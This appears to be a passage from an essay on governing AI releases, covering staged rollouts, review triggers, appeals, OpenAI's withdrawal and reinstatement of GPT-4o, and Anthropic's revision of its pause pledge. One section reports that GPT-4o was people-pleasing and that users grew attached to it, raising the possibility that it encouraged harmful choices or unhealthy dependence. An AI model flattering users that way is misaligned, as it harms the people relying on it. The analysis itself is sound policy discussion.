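Before a release, developers should schedule a later review of the decision, because they are busy and may not want to find out that they were wrong. In a *staged release*, the developer chooses a small first group of customers and writes down what it will measure and which results would stop the expansion. After a fixed period, someone compares the results with those conditions before admitting the next group.

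If one customer in 1,000 would run into a serious problem, a small first group of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the developer would need about 3,000 customers to bring that down to 5%. The first customers are also usually the most trustworthy, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence about what criminals would do later. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer can't reverse it, whatever it learns later, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The developer should therefore publish weights only after a long period of hosting the model itself, if at all.

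An *expiry date* makes a permission lapse unless someone renews it. The developer could approve the hospital release for 90 days and name a person to collect new evidence by day 75. If nobody signs a renewal by day 90, access reverts to the previous group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is weaker because it requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months, but doesn't automatically take any model offline if the report is late. Renewals can become a formality, and the evidence may not arrive in time. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models raised biological risks, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

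*Review triggers* cover events that can't wait for a scheduled review. The developer lists these events beforehand, such as a confirmed attack or a new way round the identity check, and decides who must respond, how quickly, and what happens to the model meanwhile. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 worked roughly like this, because it followed the failure of a written assumption. But a trigger is weak if the company controls when it goes off. Anthropic, for example, has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, so the deadline depends on when Anthropic makes that determination. An outside evaluator's report would be a better trigger, because the developer couldn't postpone it.

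Some mistakes will affect only a few people and set off no trigger. Those people need a way to appeal, which is why Daniels and Sabin made revision and appeal a condition of a fair process. Who hears the appeal matters a great deal, because executives who made the first decision have usually already heard the arguments and have a reputation to protect. Suppose the developer wrongly refuses 100 hospitals and they all appeal. If the same executives hear the appeals and change their minds one time in ten, 90 hospitals will still be wrongly refused. If a reviewer who judges the cases afresh is right 90% of the time, only ten will be.

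Under Anthropic's policy, staff who think the company has broken its own rules can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy does not promise this for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the Risk Reports with the officer. An outside reviewer would be more independent but might lack the evidence or the power to change anything, as Meta's Oversight Board often does.

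*Recorded dissent* preserves an objection until there is evidence to judge it by. The tester who puts the chance of an attack at 20% would write down that figure, the reasons for it and what would change it. The executive who overrules the tester would reply in writing, and at the next review someone would compare both notes with what had happened. This gradually builds the track record the developer needs to decide how much weight to give each person's estimates. The practice fails if nobody rereads the notes, or if managers treat recording an objection as answering it.

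Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish their disagreements, but it must get an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, as it has been able to since April. But the July changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. Because some of the information is very sensitive, Anthropic now has to show the complete reports to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance.

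### GPT-4o

A hosted model is technically easy to withdraw. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, and later restored it. But customers come to rely on a model they use every day, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used their feedback when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people choose a friendlier style or adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove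 GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that the improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The second withdrawal went better because OpenAI had learned what people would miss, had tried to replace it and gave them 15 days' notice. OpenAI could have avoided the first reversal by keeping the old model for three months from the start, with a published end date. The 0.1% figure is less conclusive than it looks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so many people who liked it could no longer choose it. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million users on a given day.

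GPT-4o's popularity was good evidence that people valued it, but very little evidence that it was safe. The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had grown attached to it. A chatbot that readily agrees with people can be popular and still harm some of them, for example by encouraging someone who wants to stop taking their medicine. Suppose there was a 10% chance that GPT-4o made some people unhealthily dependent on it. If users were 60% likely to protest at losing a harmless model and 90% likely to protest at losing one they depended on, the protest should have raised that 10% to about 14%. If protest was equally likely in both cases, the chance should have stayed at 10%.

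The protest did show that withdrawing a model can hurt the people who use it, and a developer should account for that harm from the beginning. In the worked example, if the disruption to users from withdrawing a harmful model counted as a further loss of 40, a hosted release would be worth 81, no better than waiting. Users' dependence on a model may also make a developer reluctant to withdraw it, even after finding a danger. The developer can reduce both problems by telling customers at the start how much notice they will get and by helping them move their work.

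OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave no safety reason for bringing GPT-4o back or for retiring it. OpenAI also kept the model in its API, the service that lets businesses build its models into their own products. That makes sense for a model few people choose, but would be harder to defend for one that OpenAI considered dangerous. The August reversal was reasonable as a product change, but if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was harming people, complaints from customers who liked it would not have been a good enough reason to restore it.

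### Anthropic drops its pledge to stop

Keeping decisions open to revision has a drawback when other people rely on them. A promise is useful to others because whoever makes it gives up some freedom to change course. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

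On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting a model's weights from government-backed hackers is now mostly a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. The company also added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap.

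Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. That made it difficult to persuade governments or other companies to act. Politicians had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

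Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while other developers continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a very expensive pause.

The argument about competition is plausible for one developer but dangerous if every developer uses it. If five developers would each stop only if the others did, they might all continue, even if each would prefer that they all stopped. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, which Amodei did from June onwards.

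Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its pledge, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and would now find Anthropic harder to trust. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with dropping it, but said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued that a commitment is only worth having if it holds in unfavourable circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been right.

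Anthropic's earlier pledge was not absolute. The policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. This was an exception, however, and Williams and Freund explain that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

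Some Anthropic staff conceded part of the criticism. Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including Thomas, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have. Thomas still thought the new policy was better and wanted critics to spend more time on whether it would work. That is a fair request, but people will find it hard to judge new promises without asking what happened to the earlier ones.

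### Evidence or pressure

The new policy came out on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, although Futurism thought it could not be overlooked. According to Thomas, staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025 and had seen drafts for at least three months. The ultimatum also concerned Anthropic's terms for military use, not this policy, and Anthropic refused it.

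Pressure from competitors is harder to rule out, because competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors' behaviour can also be evidence about how well a rule would work. If stopping would let a more reckless developer take the lead, it would reduce the danger less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic would also lose customers by stopping, but that has no bearing on how dangerous its models are. A decision-maker should therefore ask whether its reason would still justify the change if keeping the old rule did not harm its business. The table lists other ways to tell the two kinds of revision apart.

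| Question | Sign of evidence | Sign of pressure | Anthropic in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new? | A finding about the danger or the safeguard | A higher cost to the decision-maker | Both |
| Could the same reason make the rule stricter? | Yes | No | Yes for ambiguous tests, which had earlier led it to add safeguards; no for competition |
| When did the rule change? | When the finding arrived | Just before the rule became expensive | Before it reached the higher levels, but after seeing how hard they would be |
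| Who had to approve? | Someone who gains nothing from a weaker rule | The people who would pay for the old one | Its own board |
| What would bring the old rule back? | A stated condition | Nothing stated | A clear lead, or rivals with strong safeguards |

The February change therefore looks like a mixture. The strongest evidence for it is that the thresholds were ambiguous, which Anthropic could only have learned by testing models against them. But that ambiguity is a better reason to clarify the thresholds than to drop the promise to stop. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without a fixed line, the danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

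Anthropic's new policy includes a good test, which is that the company will try not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Had that rule applied to the old pledge, part of the February change would have been hard to justify, since one of Anthropic's reasons was that it might not be able to meet the security requirements alone. An impossible requirement is a good reason to rewrite a rule, but a much weaker reason to keep building the models the rule was meant to control. To justify continuing, Anthropic also needs its argument that stopping alone would make the world less safe, and it gave no estimate of how much less safe.

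The new policy does require more analysis if Anthropic relies on this argument for a particular decision. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to warn the public, and get approval from both the board and the Trust. This is a real check, although Anthropic itself would have to judge when the argument plays a major role.

Later revisions are also evidence, because a company that only responds to pressure should loosen its rules much more often than it tightens them. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, with mixed results. One April change made clear that it might still pause in situations the policy didn't list, and another gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. In July, however, it narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For example, if AI tools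 double the speed of research that would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress has not accelerated. It explained that it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But it had already revised the same threshold in April, and repeated changes make the threshold hard for outsiders to rely on.

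Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real cost to itself. The company's postponement of a training run in November is probably too short to count. It shows that Anthropic can slow down without a pledge, but not that it will when the cost is much higher, which is when a pledge would have been most useful.

Anthropic could make its remaining commitments easier to rely on by changing how it revises them. At present it has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It could let stricter rules take effect immediately but publish any weaker rule 60 days beforehand, along with the evidence for it and any objections from members of the board or the Trust. Critics would then have time to respond, and Anthropic could still change a rule that had stopped making sense.
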